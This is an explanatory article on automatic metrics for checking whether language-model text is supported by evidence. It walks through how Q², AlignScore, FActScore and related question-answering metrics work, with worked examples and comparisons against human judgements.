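# FActScore, AlignScore and Q²: automatic metrics for whether a language model's text is supported by evidence

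## What the three metrics measure and how they differ

Language models write fluent text that can contain false or unsupported claims. Checking it by hand is slow and expensive. For *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 to have people check a single machine-written biography of 110 to 150 words. Researchers have therefore built automatic metrics, including Q² (2021), AlignScore (2023) and FActScore (2023), which score how far evidence supports a generated text. The evidence is whatever text a metric checks a claim against, such as a supplied document, a Wikipedia page or a set of search results. A claim counts as supported if the evidence states or implies it.

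All three metrics divide the text into parts, check each part and average the results. They differ in the size of the parts, the source of the evidence and the model that does the checking. Only Q² generates questions from the text and looks for the answers in the evidence, although people often group all three as question-answering metrics.

### Why word overlap misses factual errors

The older way to score generated text is to count the words it shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. BLEU, from machine translation, computes the share of the generated text's word sequences that also occur in the reference. ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, also takes into account how much of the reference the text reproduces. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, gave two reasons why such counts do not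 catch factual errors. The counts need a reference, and many datasets have only one for each input, although a good summary or reply can take many forms. They also give every word the same weight. In the paper's example, "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver" means the opposite of the same sentence without "not", yet the shorter sentence contains seven of the longer one's eight words and five of its seven two-word sequences.

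A reply about coffee has the same problem in a less obvious form, and it makes a good test case for all three metrics. It comes from Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, who collected replies from two dialogue systems and marked whether each one agreed with the Wikipedia text supplied to the system. A system named dodecaDialogue produced this one:

> coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans.

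The evidence is one sentence that begins "Coffee is slightly acidic and has a stimulating effect on humans" and ends "because of its caffeine content". The reply is therefore right about stimulation but overstates the acidity. Ignoring capitalization, seven of the reply's ten words appear in the evidence, all except "very", "it" and "effects". Counting matching words therefore penalizes the harmless plural "effects" as much as the factual error "very".

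Averaging over many replies does not fix this. Honovich and colleagues computed BLEU for replies from two systems, dodecaDialogue and MemNet, using the evidence as the reference. Within each system, the consistent replies scored higher on average than the inconsistent ones. But MemNet's inconsistent replies averaged 7.5 and dodecaDialogue's consistent replies only 5.1, so BLEU ranked those two sets in the wrong order. Q² ranked them correctly, with 0.14 for the MemNet set and 0.70 for the dodecaDialogue set.

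### Consistent, supported and true

A text can agree with the one source its writer had, be supported by a large body of knowledge such as Wikipedia, or be true. Texts have some of these properties without the others more often than one might expect.

Factual consistency is agreement with one supplied source text. *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an album titled "1989" that the source document wrongly calls "1988". A summary that repeats the error is consistent with the source, though false, and correcting the title would make it inconsistent. The survey also gives a real example, in which a news article reported that a dog walker had found an injured chameleon at Marl Park, and the summary placed the animal in a Cardiff park. Marl Park is in Cardiff, but the article does not mention the city.

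*TRUE* (2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven collections of human-labelled texts, treats a summary like that as inconsistent. The argument for this strictness is that judging truth in general depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while agreement with a given text is much better defined. Q² and AlignScore both measure this kind of agreement, so what matters is that the evidence describes coffee as "slightly acidic", not how acidic it really is.

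FActScore checks claims against a large knowledge source instead of a single document. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia and said explicitly that they were not measuring global truth. A claim passes if a source that the user considers reliable supports it, and the score is the text's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) left FActScore out of its comparison of detectors partly because FActScore does not check faithfulness to a supplied document. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) scores summaries against both the source document and web pages, using four fact-checking metrics, all with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The Cardiff detail would probably pass under those rules.

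A high score on these metrics doesn't establish that a text is true, because a text that copies an error from its evidence also scores well. Wikipedia contains errors and contradictions. Min and colleagues found Wikipedia text crediting the film *Kick* with "various" awards for a first-time director, while a Wikipedia table correctly listed only one. The open web is riskier. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) describes answers that match the pages they cite, where those pages are unreliable or disinformation. There is also some direct evidence that a metric can measure agreement with a source better than it measures truth. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), people scored summaries separately as "faithful" to the article and as "factual". The scores of an entailment model, explained below, correlated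 moderately with the human scores for faithfulness and only weakly with those for factuality.

### The tools

*Question generation* (QG) takes a text and a phrase from it and produces a question that the phrase answers. Given "coffee is very acidic" and the phrase "coffee", a QG model can produce "What is very acidic?". *Question answering* (QA) finds the answer to a question in a given text, or reports that there is none. Together they can expose a factual error. For example, one summary in *TRUE* gives the American activist Phyllis Schlafly's age at death as 87, but its source gives it as 92. If QG produces a question about her age from the summary, answering it from the source gives 92 instead of 87.

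An *entailment model*, or natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that takes two texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given the source first and the summary second, it should label the Schlafly case a contradiction. The neutral class is just as important, because invented details are often absent from the source without contradicting it.

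*Retrieval* means searching a large collection for a few passages that are likely to be relevant to a claim. A metric needs retrieval to check claims against all of Wikipedia, but not to check them against one short document. Retrieval also introduces errors, because a well-supported claim looks unsupported if the search misses the right passage. The *judge model* is the model that then determines whether the passages support the claim.

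### Testing a metric against people

Researchers test a metric by comparing its scores with human judgements. A system-level test averages the scores over each system's texts and checks whether the averages rank the systems as people would. An example-level test compares the scores with human judgements of individual texts or claims.

A metric can look much better at comparing systems than at judging single replies. Honovich and colleagues simulated dialogue systems in which 5% to 25% of the replies were inconsistent, and correlated each metric's averages with the human labels. The average correlation was 0.98 for Q², 0.88 for a simple measure of shared words, and 0.31 for BLEU, with an interval for BLEU from −0.7 to 1. On single replies from the same collection, *TRUE* reports a ROC AUC of 65.9% for the shared-word measure, against 80.9% for a version of Q² with larger models.

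ROC AUC is the probability that a metric scores a random consistent text above a random inconsistent one, so 50% is chance. By this measure, word overlap is often no better than guessing. In *TRUE*, BLEU scored 49.3% and 48.6% on two collections of one-sentence news summaries, and 51.1% on FEVER, a set of short claims for checking against Wikipedia. ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE based on the longest shared subsequence, scored 47.5%, 52.9% and 49.9% on the same three. The exception is BEGIN, a dialogue collection, where BLEU scored 84.6% and ROUGE-L 86.4% because the consistent replies share far more words with their evidence than the inconsistent ones do. A high score on one dataset may therefore reflect little more than the make-up of that dataset.

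ROC AUC has the advantage of not requiring a threshold, the score below which a text counts as inconsistent. Filtering out bad texts still requires one, and ROC AUC does not show what share of the rejected texts will be inconsistent. That share depends on how common errors are, which varies widely across the collections in *TRUE*. The proportion of consistent texts is 10% in one collection and 82% in another.

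### One scheme, three metrics

Each metric divides the generated text into parts, finds evidence for each part, judges each part and averages the judgements, but the three metrics carry out these steps differently. The entries for AlignScore follow the description in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024).

| Metric | Unit | Evidence | Judge | Original use |
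|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q² | A name or noun phrase in the reply, with a question that it answers | The text supplied to the dialogue system | A QA model finds an answer in the evidence; an entailment model compares it with the phrase | Dialogue replies that draw on a supplied text |
| AlignScore | A sentence | The source document, in chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words); the best-matching chunk counts | A classifier trained to score how well a chunk supports a sentence | Generated text against a source document |
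| FActScore | An atomic fact: a short sentence carrying one piece of information | Passages retrieved from Wikipedia | A language model, prompted with the passages, the fact and "True or False?" | Long answers, specifically biographies |

The error in the coffee reply is in one adverb. How much it lowers a metric's score depends on whether any of the parts the metric checks contains that adverb, and on how many other parts there are. AlignScore splits the reply into its two sentences. Q² starts from phrases such as "coffee", and FActScore from a list of short statements that a language model first writes.

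People have since used the metrics outside their original settings. For example, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) reports AlignScore results for sentences that language models wrote from tables and other structured data.

Averaging over claims gives a text with nine supported claims and one false one a score of 90%, even if the false claim is the only one that matters to the reader. Oukelmoun and colleagues' detector, HallDetect, keeps the rest of the scheme but drops the simple average. It splits a response into claims and checks each with a small entailment model. If the evidence against any one claim outweighs the evidence for it, the whole response gets the worst possible score. This rule suits an audit, where one false statement may spoil a document, but it is much less useful for comparing long biographies, since nearly all of them would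 get the worst score.

All three metrics also fail to measure factual recall, the share of the facts needed for a good answer that the text includes. They check only what the generated text says, so they miss omissions. Wang, Cho and Lewis noted that a "summary" that copies its source gets the best possible score under their question-based approach. Min and colleagues similarly warned that a model can get a higher FActScore by offering fewer facts or declining harder questions.

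Of the three metrics, only Q² does question answering in the full sense. Even so, its result depends heavily on an entailment model, so Qi and colleagues list it among the entailment methods. AlignScore poses no questions when it scores a text, but question answering is one of the seven tasks that supplied its training data, along with entailment, fact verification, paraphrase, text similarity, information retrieval and summarization. Its developers turned questions and their answers into plain statements and trained the classifier to tell whether a passage supports them.

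In FActScore, the judge answers the same question, "True or False?", for every fact and does not have to find an answer in a text. Min and colleagues also tested a variant that generated a question for each fact and compared the answer with the expected one. It performed worse, and they attributed this to a lack of control over which questions the model generated.

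## Q²: checking a reply by asking questions about it

Honovich and colleagues designed Q² for dialogue systems that draw on a supplied passage, often a single sentence from Wikipedia. Their replies are hard to check because they mix facts from the passage with opinions, greetings and questions to the user, which need no support. The central idea of Q² comes from earlier metrics for summaries, including the one by Wang, Cho and Lewis. If a reply agrees with the passage, a question about the reply should have the same answer in both texts. If the passage contains no answer, this suggests that the reply includes unsupported information.

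### From reply to score

Q² starts by marking the named entities and noun phrases in the reply, such as "John" and "Canada" in "John lives in Canada". A question generation (QG) model then generates several questions for each phrase, with that phrase as the expected answer. The model is a version of Google's T5 language model trained on SQuAD, a large collection of reading-comprehension questions.

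Q² then filters out faulty questions. A QA model first answers each question from the reply itself, and Q² discards the question unless the answer is the marked phrase. It also discards questions about "I" or "you", because a remark like "I love cats" needs no evidence.

The filter sometimes removes useful questions. One system wrote "the symptoms of asthma are recurring and reversible", although its evidence describes the airflow obstruction as reversible, not the symptoms. For the phrase "the symptoms", the QG model generated the question "What is reversible?", which would have exposed the error. But the QA model answered "the symptoms of asthma" instead of "the symptoms", so Q² discarded the question. Another question about the same reply passed the filter and exposed the error.

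The QA model then answers the remaining questions from the evidence. Its training data, SQuAD 2.0, includes questions whose answers are not in the accompanying passage, so the model can also mark a question as unanswerable.

Finally, Q² compares the answer from the evidence with the phrase from the reply and gives each question a score:

- 1 if the two answers are identical, or if the entailment model predicts that the evidence's answer implies the reply's;
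- 0 if the entailment model predicts a contradiction, or if the evidence contains no answer;
- the word-overlap F1 of the two answers if the entailment model predicts "neutral". This is twice the number of shared words, divided by the total number of words in both answers.

The reply's score is the average over its questions, and a system's score is the average over its replies.

Earlier metrics of this kind compared answers only by their shared words, so they missed matches such as "US" and "United States" or "a book series" and "a set of novels". Q² uses the entailment model to recognize such matches, and puts the question before each answer to give the model context. For example, the model compares "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" with the same question followed by "LA".

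The Q² method does not depend on particular models. Researchers have since rebuilt it with larger ones, and *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) describes a similar check in which a prompted language model both writes and answers the questions.

### The coffee reply, question by question

The reply "coffee is very acidic. it has stimulating effects on humans" contains three noun phrases that Q² can ask about. When Honovich and colleagues ran Q² on this reply, it found no answer in the evidence to the question about acidity. The other two questions below are illustrative.

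| Phrase in the reply | Question | Answer from the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | What is very acidic? | No answer | 0 |
| stimulating effects | What does coffee have on humans? | a stimulating effect | 1 (entailed) |
| humans | Who does coffee have a stimulating effect on? | humans | 1 (identical) |

The average is (0 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. The instructions for the metric's code, in orhonovich's *q-squared* repository on GitHub, give 0.5 as the default threshold for calling a reply consistent, so the coffee reply would pass even though Q² found the error. If the reply contained only its first sentence, it would score 0.

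The result also depends on small differences in the models' outputs. Suppose the entailment model labels "a stimulating effect" and "stimulating effects" as neutral. The two phrases have four words in total, not counting the article, and share one, so the F1 is 2 × 1 / 4 = 0.5, and the average drops to exactly 0.5.

Q² never marks the adverb "very" as an answer. It can detect the mistake only because the word appears in a question, and only if the QA model does not answer that question with "Coffee". A QA model that ignores "very" would give that answer, since the evidence does describe coffee as acidic, and the reply would score a perfect 1.

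Unlike a metric that outputs a single number, Q² lets a user read the questions and see what went wrong. In a conversation about giant pandas, the evidence described the panda as a "conservation reliant vulnerable species", and the system wrote that pandas "are reliant on vulnerable species". Q² generated the question "What do they rely on?" for the phrase "vulnerable species" and found the answer "conservation" in the evidence. It scored the question 0, and the two answers show that the reply was wrong about what pandas rely on.

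### When no question survives

For some replies, the filter removes every question. Q² then uses the entailment model to compare the whole reply with the whole evidence. The score is 1 for entailment, 0 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral.

The paper describes this comparison in both directions. In one place the evidence is the premise and the reply is the hypothesis, so the model predicts whether the evidence implies the reply. In another the roles are reversed, as they are where orhonovich's instructions describe the entailment model on its own. Only the first direction fits the metric's purpose. For example, the evidence fully supports the reply "Coffee has a stimulating effect on humans", but the reply does not imply the evidence, which also mentions acidity and caffeine. Anyone who reimplements Q² has to choose a direction, and the choice could change the scores of replies that reach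 the fallback.

In the main test set, 5% to 7% of replies had no valid question, compared with about 20% of randomly sampled replies. Honovich and colleagues attribute the difference to chit-chat, which is common in ordinary dialogue but which they had mostly kept out of the test set.

### How the authors chose the labelled replies

The main test uses replies from dodecaDialogue and MemNet to conversations in Wizard of Wikipedia. In this dataset, one participant answers with the help of Wikipedia sentences. Three of the paper's authors went through randomly sampled replies until they had 150 inconsistent and 150 consistent ones from each system.

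The authors kept an inconsistent reply only if it was clear and coherent, and a consistent one only if it used the supplied evidence, which excluded replies such as "Hi, how are you?". This gave a balanced set of 600 fairly clear cases. They also labelled the other system's reply in each of these conversations, bringing the total to 1,088 labelled replies in 544 conversational contexts. On a sample of 100 replies, their labels agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

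This selection makes the test easier than ordinary use in at least one respect, because it contains little chit-chat, which causes some of Q²'s worst problems. The metric's developers also assigned the labels themselves, although their guidelines required them to ignore background knowledge and judge only against the evidence.

Q² correctly classified 77.3% of the 600 selected replies, compared with 50% for guessing. Comparing answers by word overlap alone, instead of entailment, lowered this to 73.1%. The entailment model on its own, applied to the whole reply, reached 65.3%, so the questions improved accuracy more than the entailment comparison did. Q² still misclassified about 136 replies, which is a lot for a set with few ambiguous cases.

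The average scores differ much more clearly. For dodecaDialogue, consistent replies averaged 0.70 and inconsistent ones 0.24. For MemNet, the averages were 0.76 and 0.14. Much of this difference comes from questions that the evidence doesn't answer. In an early version of the paper, which used slightly different settings, these made up 61% of the questions about dodecaDialogue's inconsistent replies and 21% of those about its consistent ones. For MemNet, the figures were 66% and 16%.

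As a control, Honovich and colleagues replaced the evidence with an unrelated passage. The average score was 0.02 when the passage came from another turn of the same dialogue and 0 when it came from a different dialogue. This shows that Q² doesn't give fluent replies high scores regardless of their evidence, but the test is easy because real errors usually stay on topic.

The authors also tested Q² with parts removed. Generating only one question per phrase, instead of several candidates, left 13% to 15% of the replies without a valid question. The authors concluded that the extra candidates improve coverage but do not help to separate consistent replies from inconsistent ones. In their figures, however, the extra candidates slightly widened the gap between the two averages, from 0.44 to 0.46 for dodecaDialogue and from 0.58 to 0.62 for MemNet.

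The filter for personal questions contributed less to separating consistent replies from inconsistent ones. Removing it from the one-question version lowered both groups' scores by similar amounts, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Surprisingly, human replies from Wizard of Wikipedia scored lower in the early version than the systems' consistent replies, averaging between 0.42 and 0.57 depending on the sample. People often add things that are not in the passage. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) cites analyses of three dialogue datasets, including Wizard of Wikipedia, which found that more than 60% of the human replies contained unsupported information. A low Q² score for a human reply may therefore be correct, even if the reply is good.

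### Simulated systems and real ones

Q²'s correlation of 0.98 with the human labels comes from simulated systems, on which the entailment model alone reached 0.92. Honovich and colleagues built these systems in a way that makes high correlations easy to get.

They took the 244 contexts in which one of the two real systems had given a consistent reply and the other an inconsistent one. To simulate each of five systems, they drew 350 of these contexts at random, with repetition, and used the inconsistent reply in 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of them. They then correlated the five systems' average scores with their shares of inconsistent replies, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

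Suppose a metric gives consistent replies an average score of *a* and inconsistent ones an average of *b*. If a share *c* of a simulated system's replies are inconsistent, its expected score is *a* − *c*(*a* − *b*). With the averages reported for Q², roughly 0.73 and 0.19, the expected score falls from 0.70 when 5% of replies are inconsistent to 0.59 when 25% are. Because this relationship is linear, any metric with *a* greater than *b* would have a perfect correlation if there were no sampling noise, however often it misjudged single replies. Averaging over 350 replies removes much of that noise, so a metric that misclassifies more than a fifth of single replies can still come close to a perfect correlation.

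The same design also explains BLEU's low correlation. The labels imply that MemNet gave the inconsistent reply in 166 of the 244 contexts and dodecaDialogue in the other 78, so switching to the inconsistent reply usually meant switching to MemNet. BLEU favours MemNet, which copies more from its evidence.

Q² has done less well on real systems, which differ in style, length and how much they copy. Thulke, Daheim and colleagues (2023), in *Task-oriented Document-Grounded Dialog Systems by HLTPR@RWTH for DSTC9 and DSTC10*, scored the finalists of two competitions for systems that answer customers' questions from FAQ pages and similar documents. Crowd workers had rated how accurately each reply reflected its document. Q²'s rank correlation with these ratings was 0.55 in the first competition and 0.79 in the second, while a simple F1 measure of the words shared with the document reached 0.80 and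 0.81.

That is not strong evidence that word overlap is the better metric. Six of the leading systems in the first competition had accuracy ratings between 4.33 and 4.39 on a five-point scale, so tiny differences in the ratings could change their order. Thulke and colleagues also note that the workers, who saw the conversation, may have marked down accurate replies that did not answer the question. Still, Q² beat word overlap in the simulations but not on these systems.

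### Tests on borrowed labels

Honovich and colleagues also tested Q² on two datasets that other researchers had labelled for different purposes. The first contains replies to conversations from Topical-Chat, in which people discuss facts from Wikipedia, news articles and Reddit. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had six dialogue researchers rate these replies on several qualities, with three ratings per reply. One rating, "Uses Knowledge", scored from 0 to 1 how well the reply used the fact it was supposed to draw on.

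In the early version of the paper, Q² had a rank correlation of 0.63 with this rating, against 0.45 for the best variant of USR, Mehri and Eskenazi's own metric. The Q² figure covered only the 258 of 312 replies for which it had a valid question. Scoring the other replies 0 raised the correlation to 0.68. The authors warned against doing this in general, because most of those replies were chit-chat, which had low ratings for not using the fact rather than for getting it wrong. The final version of Q² instead sends replies without a valid question to the entailment model, so neither figure describes it exactly.

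The rise also shows how much "Uses Knowledge" differs from factual consistency, since a harmless reply that ignores the fact gets a low rating. The range of systems was also narrow, because the same model wrote all four machine-written replies in each context, using different settings for choosing its words. People wrote the other two replies.

The second dataset, Dialogue NLI, covers whether a speaker's statements fit the same persona. In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) took sentences from conversations between people with assigned personas and reduced each to a simple fact, such as "the speaker has a dog". Two sentences with the same fact count as entailment. Contradictions include pairs that are merely unlikely to come from the same person, such as "i'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor". Honovich and colleagues treated one sentence as the evidence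 and the other as the reply.

Q² reached an accuracy of 74.5%, and the entailment model alone reached 67.4%. Only 4,327 of the 12,376 pairs in the test set are entailments, so if neutral pairs count as inconsistent, a program that always answers "inconsistent" would score 65.0%, which is a better baseline than 50%. The entailment model beat that baseline by only 2.4 percentage points, and Q² beat it by 9.5. Neither was trained on this dataset. Models that Welleck and colleagues trained on it reached up to 92.5%, on the harder task of telling entailment, neutral and contradiction apart.

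Honovich and colleagues also list two weaker models from that paper, with accuracies of 47.0% and 51.5%. Those models also chose among three labels, so the comparison makes Q² look better than it should.

### Chit-chat, pronouns and long evidence

Several of the failures that Honovich and colleagues report come from the conversational parts of a reply. In the early version, the question "What animal do i love?" caused an accurate reply about cats to score 0. The filter for personal questions catches that question, but it misses one whose answer in the reply is "my favorite color", because the personal word is in the answer and not in the question. The answer found in the evidence is then different, so the reply loses points for an opinion.

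Pronouns cause a similar problem. If the reply refers to something as "it" and the evidence uses its name, the two answers can differ even though both are right. The early version of Q² included an optional step that replaced pronouns with the words they stood for. Together with extra questions, this reduced the share of selected replies without a valid question to 4% or less, but among random replies the share remained between 16% and 20%.

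Later tests on BEGIN, a much larger dataset, found further weaknesses in Q². Dziri and colleagues built BEGIN by collecting about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems and having annotators label each as supported, unsupported or generic. Generic replies include "I don't know about that", which a user would usually prefer to an invented fact. Q² correctly gave supported replies higher scores but could not tell generic replies from unsupported ones.

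Q² also gave higher average scores to unsupported replies that reused long stretches of the evidence than to supported replies that paraphrased it. So did every other metric that Dziri and colleagues compared in this way. Among paraphrased replies alone, however, only Q² still clearly separated the supported from the unsupported.

Q² also performed worse with longer evidence. In the Wizard of Wikipedia part of BEGIN, the evidence averages 27 words. In the parts drawn from Topical-Chat and a set of conversations about films, it averages 271 and 215 words, and supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. The original validation used mostly short evidence, so it barely tested Q² on documents of even a few paragraphs.

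Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, ran the original Q² code on BEGIN. Its ROC AUC was 0.795, slightly below the 0.804 for a plain count of shared words. With a threshold tuned on separate data, Q² identified supported replies better than word overlap did, with an F1 of 0.61 against 0.53. Its F1 was 0.71 on Wizard of Wikipedia but 0.49 on Topical-Chat, though part of that drop may be because supported replies are rarer there.

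Nandwani and colleagues attribute part of Q²'s weaker performance to its ignoring the earlier turns of the conversation. A short answer may make little sense without the user's question, which leaves Q² little to generate questions from. Their own metric measures how much the evidence raises the probability that a language model assigns to a reply. It reached a ROC AUC of 0.907 with the earlier turns and 0.861 without them, so the missing turns can explain only part of the gap between it and Q².

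## Other metrics that answer questions generated from the text

Several other metrics use the same basic method as Q², but researchers designed most of them for summaries rather than dialogue. They use different models and different rules for scoring an answer, and these details greatly affect the results. In one comparison on the same news summaries, two metrics that follow almost the same steps had correlations of 0.20 and 0.47 with human ratings of consistency.

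### QAGS and FEQA

QAGS, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, generates 100 candidate questions from a summary, discards poor ones and keeps the 20 most probable. A QA model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score is the word-overlap F1 between the two answers, averaged over the questions. For example, one summary of a rugby report stated that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. The QA model answered the question "Who scored their first try of the season?" with "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the article, so the question scored 0.

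Durmus, He and Diab (2020) proposed FEQA, a similar metric that answers each question using only the article. FEQA masks a name or noun phrase in a summary sentence, turns the rest of the sentence into a question and compares the masked phrase with the answer found in the article. For example, it would mask the year in "Sally was born in 1958" and generate "When was Sally born?"

Neither metric has Q²'s entailment model, so "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" score only 0.5, not counting articles.

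The two papers tested their metrics on summaries of articles from the same two news collections. Summaries in CNN/DailyMail reuse much of the article's wording, while those in XSum are single sentences that mostly paraphrase. On 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.545 with crowd workers' judgements, compared with 0.297 for the best word-overlap score. On 239 XSum summaries, the correlations fell to 0.175 and 0.132. The workers also agreed less with each other on XSum, which makes a high correlation harder to reach.

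FEQA's correlations were 0.320 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.263 on XSum, where no other metric in the comparison had a significant correlation. These figures can't be used to rank FEQA against QAGS on either collection, because Durmus and colleagues left out summary sentences copied from the article, which are easy to judge, while Wang and colleagues kept them and told workers to mark them as consistent.

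QAGS works best with many questions. On CNN/DailyMail, its correlation was about 0.41 with 5 or 10 questions, 0.545 with 20 and 0.579 with 50. A better QA model did not help. Across three versions of the model, F1 on a reading-comprehension test rose from 76 to 84, but QAGS's correlation fell from 0.552 to 0.514.

### QuestEval: questions from the source as well

A summary can agree with its source and still leave out the main point. For this reason, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, combined questions about the summary with questions about the source. The first set measures precision much as QAGS does:

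*P* = (1 / *n*) × Σ F1(answer from the source, answer from the summary)

Here *n* is the number of questions generated from the summary. The second set measures recall:

*R* = Σ *w*(*q*) × (1 − *u*(*q*)) / Σ *w*(*q*)

The sums run over the questions generated from the source. For each question *q*, *u*(*q*) is the probability, according to the QA model, that the summary does not answer it, and *w*(*q*) is the question's weight. The final score is the harmonic mean, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

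The weights come from a separate model that predicts whether a question is important. Scialom and colleagues trained it on existing pairs of articles and human-written summaries, counting a question as important if the human summary answered it.

An accurate summary can lose points for what it omits. Suppose a summary contains no errors, so *P* is 1. The source yields three questions with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the summary clearly answers only the first. Then *R* is 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, and the final score is 0.75. With equal weights, *R* would be 1/3 and the score 0.5.

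The recall formula checks only whether the summary contains an answer, not whether the answer is right. This avoids penalizing a summary for writing "ACL" where the source has "Association for Computational Linguistics", since the two have no words in common. But a summary that names the wrong winner of a match gets full recall for the question "Who won?", and only the precision part can detect the error.

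Scialom and colleagues tested QuestEval on SummEval, a set of summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles written by 16 systems. Experts had rated each summary for consistency with the article and for relevance (how well it selected the important information). The table gives the correlations with these ratings.

| Version of QuestEval | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
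| Recall only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both, equal weights | 0.437 | 0.375 |
| Both, learned weights | 0.420 | 0.392 |

QuestEval's full score is the best of the four for relevance, but precision alone is better for consistency. Precision alone also did better on the XSum summaries from the QAGS study, reaching 0.327 compared with 0.290 for the full score. Anyone who uses QuestEval to look for factual errors should therefore report precision separately.

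Scialom and colleagues' own implementation of QAGS reached only 0.20 in this comparison. QAGS follows almost the same steps as QuestEval's precision part, so most of the gap probably comes from the choice of models and their training.

### QAFactEval: which components matter

Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) studied these choices systematically in *QAFactEval*. They looked for the best combination of components and then replaced one component at a time. They tested on SummaC, a benchmark of six datasets in which each summary is labeled either fully consistent or inconsistent. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so guessing scores 50%. The best combination reached 77.5% on the validation data.

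| Component | Best choice | Balanced accuracy with other choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases to ask about | Short noun phrases | Longest noun phrases 75.7; all types together 75.7; named entities only 66.4 |
| QG model | BART-large, trained to turn statements into questions | MixQG-base 75.1; MixQG-large 74.9; BART-large trained on SQuAD 74.3; T5-base 67.0 |
| QA model | Electra-large | Four others, 75.7 to 77.4 |
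| Comparing answers | A model trained on human ratings of answers | Answerability alone 73.3; word-overlap F1 71.7; exact match 68.4 |
| Unanswerable questions | A filter and a penalty | No filter 73.8; no penalty 72.1; neither 67.4 |

The largest losses, of 9 to 11 percentage points, came from asking only about named entities, using the T5 question generator, requiring exact matches, or dropping both the filter and the penalty. Named entities probably do badly because each summary has only about three, while the other methods find more than ten phrases.

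The best question generator writes long, sometimes clumsy questions that stay close to the summary's wording. In one summary, the football pundit Paul Merson was "not happy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad last week". The best generator produced "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?" The QA model answered "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1. MixQG-large produced the more natural "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", but the QA model answered "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored only 0.30. The summary was accurate, so the more natural question made the metric less accurate in this case.

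The filter removes questions that the summary does not answer. The penalty gives a score of 0 to questions that the source does not answer, instead of scoring the QA model's best guess. Such a guess can match by accident when the same phrase appears in both texts in different contexts. But the penalty causes errors too. An article about the rock group Twisted Sister supported the summary "The band will perform two shows", yet the QA model marked "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable. Its best guess, "Twisted Sister", would have scored 0.80.

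The small differences between QA models fit the earlier result for QAGS, but they do not show that the choice of QA model is unimportant. Every version used Electra-large to classify questions as answerable or not, so the other models only affected the answers to questions it had classified as answerable. This step is important because checking answerability alone worked better than comparing answers by word overlap.

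On the test data, QAFactEval averaged 77.8%, compared with 68.2% for QuestEval and 75.7% for the best entailment metric. The comparison is somewhat unfair to QuestEval because it used QuestEval's full score, which includes recall.

Fabbri and colleagues also trained a small network to combine the question scores with entailment scores for the summary's sentences. It reached 78.3% when trained on artificial errors, a gain of half a point, and 79.5% when trained separately on labelled summaries from each dataset. Training on all the datasets together did not help, so the best way to combine the scores seems to depend on the dataset. Getting the larger gain on a new kind of summary would therefore require labelled examples.

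### Questions written by large language models

A prompted language model can now do all the steps that once needed several specially trained models. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, GPT-3.5-Turbo generates a few yes/no questions about each summary, along with an answer key. It then answers them once from the summary and once from the article, with "Unknown" as a third option. The consistency score is the share of questions that get the same answer from both texts, including "Unknown". The hallucination score is the share answered "Yes" or "No" from the summary but "Unknown" from the article.

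Yes/no answers are easy to compare, and yes/no questions can test words that Q² never marks as answers. For the coffee reply, "Is coffee very acidic?" would directly test the wrong adverb.

The test used 6,370 BBC articles. Summaries from seven systems had average consistency scores between 0.79 and 0.83, while the summaries published with the articles scored 0.62. This low score is plausible, because an earlier manual review of that collection had found that 37% of the English summaries it examined contained information that was not in the article.

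The paper does not compare the scores with human labels, but it does check the evaluator. Because the questions come from the summary, the answers from the summary should always match the answer key. They matched only 83% to 87% of the time, although this figure also counts some formatting failures as errors. The metric also underrates TextRank, which copies two sentences from the article unchanged. Its summaries should score almost 1, but they averaged 0.80. With errors of this size, the metric cannot reliably rank seven systems whose scores span only four points.

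The paper also tested a simpler method, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo lists the facts in a summary and marks each as true or false. When it judged facts against the summary they came from, it marked 87% to 93% as true. It was thus better at checking statements than at writing and answering questions about them. GPT-3.5-Turbo is now an old model, and according to the paper, a stronger one should do better.

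Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, used two open-source models, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Linkbricks-V6-32B, for summaries of long documents, such as scientific papers and government reports. Their questions include "how" and "why" as well as names and dates. Like QuestEval, the method works in both directions, but it keeps the two scores separate:

- coverage = the number of questions from the document that the summary answers / the number of questions from the document
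- consistency = (1 / *n*) × Σ *s*, where *n* is the number of questions from the summary and *s* is the similarity of the two answers, counted as 0 unless it exceeds 0.6

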